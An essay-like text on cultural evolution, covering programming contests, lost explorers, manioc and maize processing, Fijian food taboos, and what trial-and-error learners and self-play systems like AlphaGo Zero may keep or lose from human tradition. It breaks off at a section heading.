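Real programmers can copy, improve and invent within a single piece of work. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) analysed 47,967 entries to 19 week-long contests that the software company MathWorks held between 1998 and 2012. The contests set problems too hard to solve exactly in the time available, so there was nearly always room to improve. A program scored each entry, and the code and score then became public. Unlike agents in the first tournament, participants could see who was doing best and copy that person.

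Half of all entries had a similarity above 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the leading entry at the time. At least half the lines were new in only 3.8% of entries. By the end of a contest, the best solution scored on average 40 times better than the first.

Most advances were tweaks, small changes to the leading solution. Leaps, which shared little code with it, usually failed, sometimes very badly. Tweaks outnumbered leaps by two or three to one among all entries, but by 16 to one among those that took the lead. But a successful leap improved the score about 11 times as much, on average, as a successful tweak. These averages imply that leaps contributed roughly two fifths of the total improvement.

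Copying also let people combine more ideas than any of them had looked up. An average entry contained lines from 49 original sources, although 90% of entries drew directly on five or fewer earlier entries. But the code became less varied as each contest went on. Miu and colleagues warn that participants may have neglected promising new approaches that did not immediately take the lead.

*Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2020) reports that in the same contests, participants who always stayed close to the leading solution rarely took the lead, and those who never built on it hardly ever did. The most successful participants usually stayed close to it but sometimes submitted something very different. They also submitted about ten times as many entries as the others. This gave them more chances both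 to take the lead and to vary how much they copied, so the pattern does not prove that flexibility caused their success.

Participants tended to copy high-scoring entries. They also copied previous leaders more than the scores of those leaders' entries would explain, even when the leaders had taken the lead only in a different contest.

### Does success filter what people write?

Agents in the tournament could show others only what they were doing for their own benefit, but writers can recommend things they have never done or describe things that did not work. So whether imitating text resembles copying a successful neighbour depends on why people wrote it and why others repeated it.

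In the MathWorks programming contests, only about 6% of entries beat the current leader. But participants kept copying the leading entry, so the public record contained many close copies of it, and these usually scored about as well. A model that imitated all the entries without seeing any scores would therefore still learn mostly from good solutions. Other collections of code may be less selective, since programmers often post code on forums because it fails.

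Proofs are tested differently because a reader can check each step. This filters out false arguments more than uninteresting ones, just as checking that a program runs reveals little about whether it is secure.

Opinions rarely face a comparable test. An essay on how to bring up children may spread because readers agree with it or enjoy it, whether or not any child benefits. Similarly, a novel's popularity is weak evidence that its hero's conduct would work in real life. He may eat raw kidney beans, which are poisonous, and stay well because the story requires it. Miu and colleagues designed their tournament with technology in mind, and note that researchers still debate whether storytelling and music develop in the same way.

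*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* similarly distinguishes between selecting machine-written training text because it resembles what the system already has and selecting it by testing it against the world. In one experiment, a small language model learned from its own output over ten generations. When each generation kept only the half of the output that the model rated most likely, the training text retained 5% of its original coverage of rare words, compared with 57% when the selection was random. Selection by resemblance can thus remove unusual knowledge without checking whether it is true. If people mainly repeat opinions that sound familiar, human writing may lose unusual views too.

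A model's inherited prior therefore probably contains better-tested advice on sorting a list than on how to live. But some advice on how to live may have passed a slower test that no individual writer could observe, if groups that followed it did better than groups that did not.

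## What happens to capable people who lack local cultural knowledge?

European explorers often had to live without the knowledge that local people had tested over generations. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, call this the "lost European explorer experiment". A party gets stuck in a place where local people are flourishing, and its members die or suffer terribly. Those who survive often do so because of local hospitality. Boyd and colleagues use such cases to argue against the psychologists John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker, who hold that humans can live almost anywhere because they are clever enough to work out tools and techniques on the spot.

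### Burke and Wills on Cooper Creek

In late 1860 Robert O'Hara Burke, William John Wills, John King and Charles Gray left a depot on Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior, for the north coast. They had camels, a horse and food for 12 weeks. They reached the coast, but the round trip took about four months and Gray died on the way back. The other three arrived at the depot on the evening of 21 April 1861. The men stationed there had left earlier that day, after burying some food under a tree.

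The Yandruwandha people, who lived along the creek, caught fish by stretching finely woven nets across waterholes overnight, and people in the region stored dried food. In droughts they relied on nardoo, a low fern whose hard spore cases lie on the mud after the plant dies. Philip Clarke, in a chapter reprinted in the Milparinka Heritage and Tourism Association's *Published documents relating to the culture and language of Aboriginal people* (2023), says people made the cases edible by pounding them, rinsing the meal with water and baking it into cakes.

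The explorers tried twice to walk to Mount Hopeless, the nearest settlement to the south, and turned back both times for lack of water. The Yandruwandha gave them fish and nardoo cakes, but King recalled in *Narrative of John King* that the explorers could not explain that they wanted to see where it grew. On 10 May Wills went looking for nardoo and complained in his journal (Project Gutenberg text) that he could not find "a single tree of it". A week later King noticed the spore cases on the ground. Wills thought they could now support themselves even if they had to wait for rescue.

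Wills and his two companions gathered and pounded nardoo for most of June. In *Journal of a trip from Cooper's Creek towards Adelaide*, Wills recorded on 12 June that he was digesting it better but his legs felt weaker. Three days later he decided to eat less of it and chew tobacco. By 20 June the three men were eating four to five pounds a day between them, and he wrote, "I cannot understand this nardoo at all". In his last entry, at the end of June, he noted that nardoo satisfied his appetite but seemed to give no nourishment. He and Burke died soon afterwards.

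King followed footprints in the sand to a Yandruwandha camp. The people there fed him, and he shot birds for them and treated a woman's sore arm. He stayed with them until a relief party found him on 15 September. Henrich and McElreath write in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* that he wandered off delusional and that the Yandruwandha rescued him, but King himself described a deliberate search. His survival is better evidence for the value of hospitality than of learning, since he ate what others had prepared and may never have learned to prepare it properly himself.

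### What was wrong with the nardoo?

Nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that destroys thiamine (vitamin B1). Severe thiamine deficiency causes beriberi, which damages the nerves and heart. King had nerve damage for the rest of his life, which fits beriberi.

Nobody knows exactly which step the explorers got wrong. According to *Wernicke’s encephalopathy*, a medical review, nardoo's enzyme withstands high temperatures, so baking may not have made the flour safe. The review mentions speculation that the explorers didn't soak it long enough. But Clarke quotes an observer from the 1890s who described people pounding the cases, mixing the flour with water, kneading it and baking it in ashes, with no long soaking. A Yandruwandha man also served Wills a bowl of raw nardoo flour and water, which Wills took to be a delicacy.

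Diet may explain part of the difference. Friends of the Australian National Botanic Gardens' *Burke and Wills and Nardoo* states that local preparation neutralised only some of the enzyme, and that the Yandruwandha got the vitamins they needed from the many other foods they ate. The explorers may therefore have known neither how to prepare nardoo nor how to find enough other food to eat with it.

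Beriberi was probably only one of the causes of death. The National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills* gives malnutrition as the cause, hastened by beriberi. Wills was already weak and ill in May, and he spent cold nights in ragged clothes. He blamed a lack of fat and sugar.

Two other groups from the same expedition did better. Months earlier, two members had run short of food and water near Torowoto, south of Cooper Creek. Their Aboriginal guide, Dick, left them with local people and went for help, walking for the last eight days because his horse was lame. The pair lived for weeks on a small daily amount of nardoo flour and survived. The 12 men of the relief party had two Aboriginal guides, ate wild greens and mostly stayed healthy on Cooper Creek. Both comparisons suggest that local knowledge helped, but Clarke notes that the relief party also travelled in a mild season, and neither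 group had just walked to the north coast and back.

Popular accounts often blame the explorers' contempt for Aboriginal people, with some basis. Burke once knocked nets of fish out of people's hands and told King to fire, because he feared that if he was too friendly they would always be at his camp. However, Phoenix (2017), a doctoral thesis on the expedition, shows that local guides led the party for much of the way to Cooper Creek. When Burke's group set off for the north coast, it asked one or two of the Yandruwandha to come along in exchange for a camel pad they had admired, but they refused. They also signalled to both Wills and King, after each had been their guest for a few days, that it was time to leave. A newcomer can learn from local people only if they are willing to teach him and he can understand them.

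### Franklin's crew on King William Island

Sir John Franklin's expedition sailed from England in May 1845 to complete a northwest passage through the Canadian Arctic. It had two ships, a large library and food for three years. Boyd and colleagues describe it as the best-equipped expedition in the history of British polar exploration. In September 1846 ice trapped the ships off King William Island. Twenty-four of the 129 men had died by April 1848. The other 105 left the ships and headed south, taking boats loaded with supplies, and all of them died.

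The Netsilik Inuit had lived in the area for almost a thousand years. They made layered clothing from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur was the right thickness. Their snow houses had a low entrance tunnel that kept heat in, and a lining of skins that let the room reach 10 to 20°C without melting the walls. They burned seal fat in stone lamps because there was no wood. To catch a seal, a hunter found one of its breathing holes in the ice, covered most of the opening with snow and fixed a piece of down over the rest. He waited, sometimes for hours, until the down moved, then struck with a harpoon. These techniques depended on one another, since hunters could not wait in the cold without the clothing, and without seals there was no fat for the lamps.

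Boyd and colleagues attribute the deaths to starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead from the tinned food. Later work has weakened the case for lead and scurvy. Swanston, Varney and colleagues (2018), in *Franklin expedition lead exposure*, mapped lead in the bones and teeth of crew members. Men who died in the first winter had patterns similar to those of men who lived up to two years longer, and the crew's lead levels were not unusual compared with those of sailors from a naval cemetery in Antigua. They concluded that the evidence did not support a pivotal role for lead. They also cite a study that found no sign of scurvy in the bones, although scurvy leaves signs there only once a patient starts to recover. Other researchers have proposed zinc deficiency, tuberculosis with Addison's disease, and botulism. Starvation has the best support, because Inuit witnesses described starving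 men and the bones show evidence of cannibalism.

Better hunting might not have saved everyone. Twenty-four men died before April 1848, while the expedition still had its ships, so they may not have died from lack of food. The remaining 105 might have gone hungry even with Netsilik skills, because they were a large party. Boyd and colleagues call the island rich in animals but the wider habitat unproductive even by Arctic standards, and the Inuit there lived in small groups. Local people sometimes went hungry too. Up Here, a magazine about northern Canada, reports that the Inuit historian Louie Kamookak was born in 1959, a famine year, when his mother was too hungry to produce milk.

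The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen later spent two winters on the same island. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds. His crew survived and completed the first voyage through the passage. Another party, which searched the island for traces of Franklin, relied on an Inuk hunter named Tulugaq. Heinrich Klutschak, a member of that party, credited Tulugaq with the success of their plans for a full year, according to Canadian Geographic.

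### What the cases can show

In these cases, intelligence and motivation did not make up for the lack of knowledge built up over generations, given the time and number of trials available. Capable people therefore cannot always work out how to live in a new place. The cases do not show whether these people could have done so with more time, better health or a safer way to experiment.

A case report cannot isolate a cause, because many things went wrong at once, and it depends on which records survive. Wills left a journal that shows what he tried and when. Franklin's men left only one known document about their movements after they lost contact with the outside world, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Shipwrecks From John Franklin's Doomed Arctic Expedition*. Boyd and colleagues write that two years was not enough for the crew to learn the skills they needed, but nobody knows how hard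 they tried to hunt seals or whether they asked the Inuit to teach them.

A few famous disasters also cannot show how often stranded people fail. Estimating that rate would require a list of stranded parties compiled without regard to how they ended. Some castaways survived without local teachers. Alexander Selkirk, a Scottish sailor, lived alone for more than four years on an uninhabited Pacific island, where he hunted goats that earlier visitors had introduced. The climate was mild and he already knew how to use a gun and a knife, so his case is weak evidence about the Arctic. But it is a reminder that the danger depends on how far a new place differs from what people already know.

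Boyd and colleagues have a second kind of evidence that avoids some of these problems. In the 1820s an epidemic struck the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland and killed many of the older people who knew how to make things. Custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The group lost kayaks, bows and fishing spears, and could no longer hunt caribou. The survivors were used to living in the Arctic and remembered that the tools had existed, but they went without them for about 40 years, while their numbers fell, until migrants from Baffin Island reintroduced them around 1862. The kayaks they then built resembled Baffin Island kayaks, which suggests that they copied the tools instead of reinventing them.

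### Six weeks or a million attempts

Six weeks passed between the day King found nardoo and Wills's last journal entry. If a man had to eat nardoo prepared in a new way for a week before he could tell whether his strength was returning, he could test six recipes in that time. Only five yes-or-no choices, such as whether to soak the flour overnight, would give him 32 recipes to try. Early failures would also make later trials harder, and by 23 June Wills was too weak to crawl out of his shelter.

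If each independent attempt has a chance s of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^n. When s is one in a thousand, six attempts give a 0.6% chance of success and 5,000 attempts give more than 99%. A learner who can fail safely can therefore make success very likely by trying enough times.

This changes when errors can be fatal. If each attempt also has a probability d of killing the learner, the chance of succeeding before dying is only s/(s + d), even with unlimited time. If d is 10% and s is still one in a thousand, that is about 1%. Extra time barely helps such a learner, who needs safer attempts or a better first guess, and copying a local method can provide both.

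A language model can still try again after writing a faulty program. The short RLVR runs in *Priming Base Models*, described earlier, included about 82,000 attempts across many tasks, and a game-playing system may play millions of games against itself. A long tradition also draws on many trials, because when a Netsilik hunter made a fatal mistake, others could remember it and carry on. Burke's party could not fail safely many times and had no long local tradition to draw on, so its failure is poor evidence that trial and error cannot rediscover what a culture knows when failures do little harm.

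But many real tasks resemble the stranded party's situation in at least one respect:

| Task | When an error becomes visible | Can the learner try again? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a function that has good tests | Within seconds | Yes, almost for free |
| Living on an unfamiliar food | After weeks | Only while strength lasts |
| Choosing a drug with delayed side effects | After months or years | Not for patients already harmed |
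| Building a bridge to a new design | Perhaps after decades | At great expense |
| Deleting the only copy of a hospital's records | Almost at once | No |

Simulation can make some of these tasks safe to practise, provided that the simulator includes whatever causes the harm. Nobody had discovered thiamine in 1861, so a simulator built then might have scored a diet by its weight and how well it satisfied hunger. Nardoo did well on both. A learner could have made a million attempts in that simulator and still recommended nardoo, which Wills was eating when he died.

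Where nobody can build an adequate simulator, other people's past trials may be the only large supply of trials available. Some of the results survive as procedures, and Henrich and McElreath point out that people often follow these with little or no understanding of why they work.

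## Which useful customs would a trial-and-error learner abandon?

An opaque norm is a custom that benefits the people who follow it, although they cannot say or easily discover why. Trial and error will tend to remove such a norm if following it takes effort and the benefit never shows up in a learner's own results. The benefit may arrive years later, go to somebody else, or consist of avoiding a rare accident. The best-documented examples concern food.

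### Bitter manioc

Manioc, also called cassava, is a starchy root that grows well in poor soil. Its cells store a compound called linamarin. When the root is damaged, an enzyme in the cell walls breaks linamarin down into a product that releases hydrogen cyanide (Nzwalo and Cliff, 2011, *Konzo*). The poison protects the plant from insects and other animals. Cooks can make the root safe by crushing or soaking it, which lets the cyanide form and escape before anyone eats it. Boiling a whole root works poorly because heat disables the enzyme. According to *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*, a European food-safety review, boiling usually leaves at least half of the cyanide.

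Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash manioc roots to separate the liquid, fibre and starch. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them. This work takes about a quarter of their day, according to the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*, excerpted in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* In *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop*, Wilson and Dufour (2017) suggest that the women accept the work partly because the more toxic varieties yield more.

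Henrich imagines a Tukanoan mother who decides that the purpose of all the steps in processing manioc is to remove the bitter taste. She finds that boiling alone removes it and that nobody gets a stomach ache, so she drops the other steps and has more time for her children. Years or decades later, her family develops goitres and nerve damage from the remaining cyanide. She could hardly have foreseen this, because her neighbours process their manioc properly and she has rarely, if ever, seen anyone with cyanide poisoning.

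### The price of a skipped step

Suppose a cook saves 1 unit of effort a day by skipping a step, but skipping it makes her ill after 3,650 days. If the illness is as bad as 10,000 units of effort, she ends up 6,350 units worse off, because she saved only 3,650.

Discounting can change the choice. If the discount factor γ is 0.999 per day, a reward loses half its weight in about 23 months. The daily savings are then worth

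1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^3649 = (1 − γ^3650)/(1 − γ) ≈ 974,

while the illness counts for only 10,000 × γ^3650 ≈ 259. The learner skips the step, even if it knows exactly what will happen.

| Learner | Value of the savings | Value of the harm | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 3,650 | 10,000 | Keeps the step |
| γ = 0.9996 per day | 1,920 | 2,322 | Keeps the step |
| γ = 0.999 per day | 974 | 259 | Skips it |
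| No discounting, but the trial ends after a year | 365 | 0 | Skips it |

Slightly changing γ or ending the trial early reverses the choice. Real learners have a harder problem because they don't know about the illness in advance. When it comes, they have to connect it to a step they dropped thousands of meals earlier.

Rare harm causes a different problem. Suppose that skipping a step saves 1 unit each time, but one time in 10,000 it causes an immediate loss of 50,000 units. The average loss from skipping is 5 units, more than the 1 it saves, but a cook who skips the step 1,000 times has a 90% chance of seeing nothing go wrong. A system that pools a million attempts would see about 100 accidents, so shared experience can solve this problem unless the reward leaves out the losses of the people harmed. In that case, more attempts only make the learner surer that skipping is better.

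### A shortcut in Zaire

Women in the Bandundu region of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, shortened their manioc processing. Banea, Poulter and Rosling recorded the reasons through interviews and observation in *Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire*. The women used to soak the roots for four or five nights. In 1975 a new highway brought traders from the capital, who asked for roots soaked for only two or three nights because roots soaked longer were softer and broke up on the lorries. Women in a hurry to sell then often cut the soaking to one or two nights. In dry seasons, most families also ate some of the roots meant for sale.

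Outbreaks of konzo followed. This disease suddenly and permanently paralyses both legs. Nzwalo and Cliff report that it follows several weeks of eating manioc high in cyanide while getting too little protein. They caution that the evidence for cyanide as the cause comes mostly from comparing communities, and that no other source of cyanide is known to do the same damage.

The women of Bandundu knew that short-soaked roots could cause headaches and vomiting within hours. Of the 50 whom Banea and colleagues interviewed individually, 58% said people took shortcuts to sell more and 28% said they did so to save time. Their choice therefore looks less like Henrich's innocent mistake than like the heavy discounting in the example above, by people who needed money immediately. Konzo was harder to trace to the roots. Health workers in Mozambique at first blamed a virus, and some people in Congo saw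 it as sorcery or divine punishment.

Guessing which shortcuts were dangerous would not have worked well either. Banea and colleagues had two local women prepare flour in three shortened ways. Flour from small pieces of root soaked for one night contained 26 milligrams of cyanide equivalents per kilogram, against a safe level of 10. Flour from roots soaked for two nights contained 185 milligrams, about seven times as much, even though the longer soak would seem more careful. The extra night softened the roots, which gave thin pieces that dried quickly in the sun, and the reaction that removes the poison nearly stopped once they were dry.

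In neighbouring Bas-Zaire, all 20 women interviewed soaked their roots for at least four nights, and there were no reports of konzo outbreaks. These villages were less poor and had sold manioc to the capital for decades. They also ate chikwangue, a steamed paste that cooks can make only from soft, well-soaked roots. A woman who shortened the soaking would have spoiled her next meal, so she had a reason to keep the custom even if she didn't know it also protected her from konzo.

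*Making cassava flour safe using the wetting method* reports that Mozambican women switch to fermenting cassava roots in heaps when people fall ill during droughts. This method leaves about a sixth of the linamarin in the flour, which is still too much to prevent konzo. The women learned from experience to correct the harm that appeared within hours, but not konzo, which develops more slowly.

### Does the bread simply taste better?

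Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that Tukanoan women need blind faith in their ancestors to keep processing manioc. The laborious early steps have the obvious benefits of removing bitterness and preventing immediate sickness. The final step, which Henrich's argument depends on most, is mostly waiting. Mercier and Morin asked the anthropologist Darna Dufour, who did most of the original research, whether the wait affected the bread. She replied that it gave the bread a more sourdough taste and a better texture, and that people often commented on how well a woman made her bread.

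If so, a Tukanoan cook who learned by trial and error might well keep the last step, because she would taste the difference within days. But Mercier and Morin acknowledge that the Tukanoans may like the sour bread because they grew up with it. They suggest testing this by offering both kinds to people from several cultures.

Social learning can pass on what people want as well as what they do. Babies dislike chilli peppers, whose active ingredient triggers a pain receptor, but Henrich describes how children in the Mexican highlands gradually come to love them without any pressure from adults. People are more likely to keep a custom they have learned to like, because they enjoy following it. A learner rewarded only for avoiding symptoms of cyanide poisoning until bedtime, or for saving effort, lacks this reason to keep a custom.

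### Maize and lime

Indigenous peoples of Mesoamerica have long cooked maize in water with lime, a strong alkali, or with wood ash. They steep the kernels overnight, wash off the lime and loosened hulls, and grind the rest into dough. This process, nixtamalization, helps prevent pellagra, a disease that causes inflamed skin, diarrhoea and dementia and can be fatal.

Pellagra results from a lack of niacin (vitamin B3) and of tryptophan, an amino acid the body can convert into niacin. Most of the niacin in maize is bound to larger molecules. In cereals generally, the body can use only about 25 to 30% of bound niacin, according to *Biological Properties of Vitamins of the B-Complex, Part 1*. *Traditional Foods From Maize (Zea mays L.) in Europe* cites measurements in which alkaline treatment freed between 8 and 65% of the total niacin. How the treatment helps is still disputed, and *Extrusion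 and nixtamalization conditions influence the magnitude of change in the nutrients* describes evidence that it does so mainly by improving the balance of amino acids.

Europeans adopted maize without the lime. A Spanish physician, Gaspar Casal, published the first description of pellagra in 1763, and the disease spread through Italy and France and as far as Romania and Turkey among people who lived mostly on maize. By 1915 the American doctor Joseph Goldberger had shown that a deficiency, not a poison in the maize, caused it. Chemists took another two decades to identify the missing vitamin, as *Balancing NAD+ deficits with nicotinamide riboside* recounts. During the more than 170 years between the first description and a chemical explanation, cooks in Mexico could prevent the disease by preparing maize with lime, as their mothers had.

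She may have had other reasons to use lime. It softens the kernels and loosens their hulls, and TheCollector's *Nixtamalization* reports that some researchers think easier grinding helped the practice to spread. Someone with access to a mill would lose that reason and might then stop using lime, with no sign at first that anything was wrong. The European case shows how long a population can go without rediscovering a useful custom, but it is not an example of abandoning one, since Europeans never had it.

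### Fish that pregnant women avoid

*The evolution of cultural adaptations* (Henrich and Henrich, 2010) examines a custom on Yasawa Island in Fiji that protects against a rarer harm, poisoning by ciguatera toxins. Microscopic reef organisms produce these toxins, which build up along the food chain and reach dangerous levels in some large fish. Poisoning causes diarrhoea and abnormal sensations that can last for months. The toxins can also harm a foetus and reach an infant through breast milk. In a random sample of 60 adults, 58% had suffered fish poisoning at least once.

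Henrich and Henrich gave women from three villages a list of 17 foods and asked which were taboo in pregnancy. More than 87% named each of five potentially toxic animals: rock cod, barracuda, moray eel, shark and sea turtle. Villagers otherwise eat all five regularly and prize the turtles and morays. The researchers then interviewed 75 women about 269 pregnancies to find out when they had been ill.

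| Period of a woman's adult life | Chance of fish poisoning per year |
|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 7.0% |
| Pregnant | 4.3% |
| Breastfeeding | 2.7% |

The comparison relies on memory, and nearly every woman observed the main taboos, so there was no comparison group that ignored them. Women may also have changed their diet for other reasons. Many felt sick and avoided all fish in early pregnancy, although the rate was still below 5% in the last 28 weeks. Henrich and Henrich accept that their figures do not prove the taboos caused the difference.

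Even if the taboos did prevent poisonings, a woman could hardly have discovered this herself. The average mother in the study spent 2.7 years of her life pregnant. At these rates, the taboos would prevent about one poisoning in pregnancy for every 14 women. Most women who ignored them would notice nothing, and a few who obeyed would fall ill anyway. The harm would also fall partly on a child who could not report it. In a supplement to *Adaptive Taboos*, Henrich and Henrich call the available information both rare and noisy.

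Fewer than 5% of the women said they had learned anything about the taboos from direct experience. Most had learned from mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law, and almost a quarter from *yalewa vuku*, older women known for their knowledge of medicine and childcare. A young mother who copies a respected grandmother with a healthy family is using evidence she lacks herself, because the grandmother's habits have had decades to take effect, although any one of them may have contributed nothing.

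A taboo can be useful for reasons other than the ones people give. A health official in Kiribati, quoted in *Socio-Ecological Factors That Influence Infant and Young Child Nutrition in Kiribati*, said that pregnant women avoid octopus because they believe the baby would otherwise be bald. Fishing communities in Madagascar associate eating moray eel with witchcraft, and *Antenatal Food Avoidances in Madagascar Suggest an Evolutionary Link Between Subsistence Patterns* suggests that such beliefs may still protect mothers from real dangers. In Fiji, women also expected the community to be angry with anyone who broke a taboo, so a woman who broke one would face an immediate penalty whatever she believed about fish.

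### Copying steps that nobody can explain

People readily copy steps whose purpose they can't see, which psychologists call over-imitation. In a typical experiment, someone opens a puzzle box to get a toy or snack and adds unnecessary steps, such as tapping the box. Henrich reports that children and adults tend to copy these steps even when they are alone, when they think the experiment is over, or when the experimenter has told them to leave out anything irrelevant. If the box is hard enough to understand, the tendency grows with age. People in the Kalahari Desert show it at least as strongly as Western students.

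This habit would keep a family soaking its manioc, and also tapping the pot. A critical learner, who experiments only when a copied behaviour fails, would also keep the full manioc procedure, because the bread is good and nobody is ill. The greater danger is a learner who keeps looking for improvements and counts a shorter procedure with the same visible result as an improvement.

In 2019, Derex and colleagues tested whether a technology can improve when nobody understands it. They used a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track, with a movable weight on each of its four spokes. Students in France had five attempts to make the wheel roll faster by moving the weights. Each student then passed the last two arrangements, with their speeds, to the next person in a chain of five. Across 14 chains, the average speed on the final attempt rose from 124 metres per hour for the first student to 146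 for the last, close to the maximum of about 154. The students also predicted which of two wheels would roll faster in ten comparisons. The first students in the chains averaged 4.6 out of 10, and the last averaged 4.5.

In a second set of chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but the wheels improved no faster. Most theories were irrelevant or covered only one of the two physical principles involved. Students who inherited a theory about one principle understood the other less well, partly because they tried a narrower range of wheels.

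Morin disputes the conclusion in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*. He argues that imperfect understanding is still understanding, and points out that the students avoided arrangements that would have reduced both acceleration and speed. Robert Boyd, one of the experimenters, thinks the balance of evidence still favours accumulated culture over individual insight. The students saw each wheel's speed immediately, so the experiment supports the idea that people can improve a design they only partly understand when feedback is quick, which is also when trial and error works best. It does not test whether they would keep a feature whose benefit appeared ten years later.

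### Customs worth losing

The customs around manioc, maize and Fijian fish are well known because they turned out to work, so counting only such cases greatly exaggerates how often an unexplained custom has a hidden benefit. Henrich and Henrich suspected from the start that fish poisoning mattered and deliberately put toxic species on their list, although the women named much the same species when asked without a list.

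The same villages had taboos with no apparent use. Between 13% and 37% of women avoided foods such as octopus, pork and freshwater eels during pregnancy. Freshwater eels are not toxic, but villagers see them as similar to morays, so some women may have extended the moray taboo to them.

Elsewhere, taboos may do harm. In fishing households in Indonesia, mothers kept fish from infants because they thought it caused allergies or upset stomachs. *Dietary diversity and fish consumption of mothers and their children* reports that in the wet season, 32% of mothers ate fish when their child did not. Mothers taught these taboos to their daughters, much as in Fiji, so how a custom spreads is little evidence of whether it is good. *Motivations for food prohibitions during pregnancy and their enforcement mechanisms*, a study from Ghana, notes that pregnancy taboos usually conflict with modern nutritional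 advice. Some customs benefit people other than those they restrict. In parts of Papua New Guinea, women may not eat fresh meat or certain fruits, and *Food taboos* interprets such rules as a tendency of one section of society to reserve foods for itself.

Trial and error could remove some of these customs if the learner measured the right outcome. Casual experience may not be enough. Some South African women in *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences* blamed ringworm in local children on mothers who had eaten fish, potatoes or peaches in pregnancy, although no research has established such a link. A deliberate test works better. In *Control of konzo in DRC using the wetting method on cassava flour*, Banea, Nahimana and colleagues taught the women of one Congolese village a new way to treat flour, and its cyanide content fell below 10 parts per million.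 The new method improved on a traditional treatment that people had already shortened because of poverty. Tradition alone may also fail when conditions change, since drought can raise the cyanide in cassava beyond what the usual methods remove.

### A test for any norm

A trial-and-error learner will keep a norm that takes effort only if its reward reflects the norm's benefit. The benefit must arrive before the trial ends, be large enough after discounting, and occur often enough for the learner to notice. The reward must also count any part of the benefit that goes to other people.

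| Norm | When the benefit appears | Does a reward for the cook's own meals and effort count it? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soaking manioc until it is soft enough for chikwangue | At the next meal | Yes | Kept |
| Removing the last of the cyanide | After weeks or years | Only through taste, if at all | Dropped, unless people like the taste |
| Adding lime to maize before grinding it by hand | The next day | Yes | Kept |
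| Avoiding toxic fish in pregnancy | Rarely, and often in the child | No | Dropped, unless others punish it |
| Avoiding freshwater eels in pregnancy | Never | No | Dropped |

In the last two rows, a learner gains a more varied diet by dropping each taboo, and its reward doesn't distinguish the mistake from the improvement.

The same test applies to programmers' norms. A comment that explains an odd line of code may save a colleague hours next year, but writing it never raises the score if the reward depends only on whether the program passes its tests today. A model may still write the comment out of habit inherited from human text, because training doesn't discourage a habit that leaves the score unchanged. If the reward also favours shorter answers, the comment lowers the score, so training discourages it, much as the effort of grating manioc discourages a mother who can't see the benefit.

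## How did self-play systems surpass human tradition in games?

Board games suit trial and error unusually well, and they supply the clearest cases of computer programs outgrowing a human tradition. A Go player who abandons a traditional move knows the result by the end of the game, and all that counts is who won, whereas a cook who skips a step in the manioc procedure may wait years for the consequences.

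In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Over thousands of years, players have passed down their knowledge through proverbs, books and *joseki*, standard sequences of moves in the corners of the board.

Long before they mastered Go, programs had learned other games by self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon reached master level at backgammon this way in the early 1990s. After each move, it shifted its estimate of who would win towards its estimate for the next position, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues count TD-Gammon among the predecessors of AlphaGo Zero, which they introduced in their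 2017 paper *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. They point out that TD-Gammon and similar programs relied on input features that people had designed.

### The loop in AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, began training the first AlphaGo on thousands of games played by human amateurs and professionals, according to *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017). One network learned to predict the human moves, and reinforcement learning then improved it. A second network learned to estimate who would win. A search program used the first network to choose which moves to consider and the second to judge the resulting positions. This version beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. A similar but larger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. Language models are also trained first by imitation and then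 by reward.

AlphaGo Zero skipped the imitation of human games and began with a single network whose weights were random. Given a board position, this network returns a probability p for every move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, which takes about 0.4 seconds. At every branch, a simulation follows the move with the highest value of

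Q + kp√N / (1 + n).

Q is the average v of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, N is the number that have tried any move from the same position, and k is a constant. At first, the moves that the network proposes get the most simulations. As n grows, the second part of the formula shrinks, and a move continues to get simulations only if it leads to good positions.

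Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 50% and move B only 10%. Most early simulations try A, but the few that try B reach better positions, so later simulations try B more often. If B ends up with 1,000 of the 1,600 simulations, its search probability is 62.5%. Training then raises the network's own probability for B from 10% towards 62.5%. When a similar position comes up again, the network favours B from the start, so the search can use its simulations to explore what follows.

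The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner. For each position in the game, z is +1 if the player whose turn it was went on to win, and −1 otherwise. Training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights, where π is a move's search probability and the sum runs over all moves. The first part improves the network's judgement of who is winning. The second makes its proposals resemble the outcome of the search. The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which find better moves still.

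Each network started with what earlier searches had found, none of which came from people, and added discoveries of its own. DeepMind added random noise to the network's proposals so that any move could be tried. A new network began generating the training games only if it beat the current best in more than 55% of 400 games.

### Imitation against self-play

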